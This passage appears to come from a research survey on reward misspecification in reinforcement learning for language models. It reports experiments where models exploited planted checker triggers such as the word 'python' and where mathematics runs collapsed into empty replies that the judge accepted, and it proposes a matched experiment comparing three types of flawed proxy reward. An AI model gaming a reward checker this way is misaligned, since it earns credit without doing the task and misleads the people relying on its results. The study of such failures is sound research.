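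According to the survey, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* isolated this effect by planting errors in an answer checker. When the checker accepted any reply containing the trigger word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. All three errors add a spurious feature to the reward, so classifying them by type would not have distinguished the one that caused collapse from the harmless one. The size of the loss instead tracked how often the starting model produced the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger earned.

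Whether a model finds such a trigger can depend on chance. In another experiment in the survey, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty replies that the judge accepted. These runs locked into the behavior within about 170 steps. As with the ramp-blocking cars, averaging the runs would have hidden how abrupt the failures were.

Random errors are different because the model can't learn to trigger them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted unit-test results at varying rates. According to the survey, corrupting up to 15% of whole groups of replies kept the best result within two points of a clean run, while corrupting 10% of individual replies lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The experiment didn't include tests that miss the same bug every time, so it provides little evidence about scope errors.

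Random errors can still produce a threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, define J as the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their simplified model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. Training on Python problems reproduced this switch at zero.

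Rad and colleagues call the switch a phase transition, but they varied the quality of the reward, not the capability of the model. The switch looks sharp only after long training. Learning is slow when J is near zero, so after a fixed number of steps the formula gives an accuracy that changes smoothly with J. The direction of the errors also mattered. With J at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6% when most accepted incorrect ones, compared with 20.8% with no errors.

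### A matched test of the three types

These experiments use different models, tasks and sizes of error, so differences between their curves can't be attributed to the type of misspecification. A direct test would use one model, one task and three proxies, one of each type, all equally correlated with the true reward at the start.

Coding would suit such a test because a program can compute every reward. Suppose the true reward combines the share of tests a program passes with how fast it runs, over 25 categories of input. The experimenter samples programs from the starting model and rescales both terms to a standard deviation of 1, so that the true reward is f₁ + f₂. If the two terms are uncorrelated in this sample, the experimenter can give each proxy a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward as follows:

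- Misweighting: the proxy is f₁ + wf₂. Its correlation with the true reward is (1 + w)/√(2(1 + w²)), which equals 0.8 at w = 1/7.
- Ontological mismatch: the proxy replaces speed with another quantity, such as the shortness of the program, scaled the same way and uncorrelated with f₁. If this quantity has a correlation of c with speed, the proxy's correlation is (1 + c)/2, so c must be 0.6.
- Scope error: the proxy measures both terms on only m of the 25 categories. If the categories vary equally and independently, the correlation is √(m/25), so m must be 16.

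Real programs that handle one category well usually handle others well too, so the experimenter would have to drop more than nine categories. If the terms are uncorrelated, the target correlation also can't be below 0.71, because no positive weight on speed brings the misweighted proxy's correlation lower than that.

The experimenter would then train several model sizes on each proxy, with several random seeds, and record the true reward throughout training. One set of control runs would use the true reward and another would use random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, so a rise in true reward alone would not show that the model learned anything from the proxy. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the experiment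 would be worth repeating with another model family.

Even with equal correlations, the proxies could differ in other ways, so before training the experimenter should also measure how often the starting model writes programs that each proxy overrates and how much extra reward those programs receive. The product of these two measurements predicted the damage from planted triggers.

An experiment needs at least four proxies of each type, all chosen before training starts. With only one, the result could reflect that particular proxy rather than its type. Even if every proxy of one type failed and none of another did, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.1 with three of each and 0.03 with four. If proxies of the same type differ from one another as much as they differ from proxies of other types, knowing the type adds nothing to a forecast based on the correlation and the starting model's habits.
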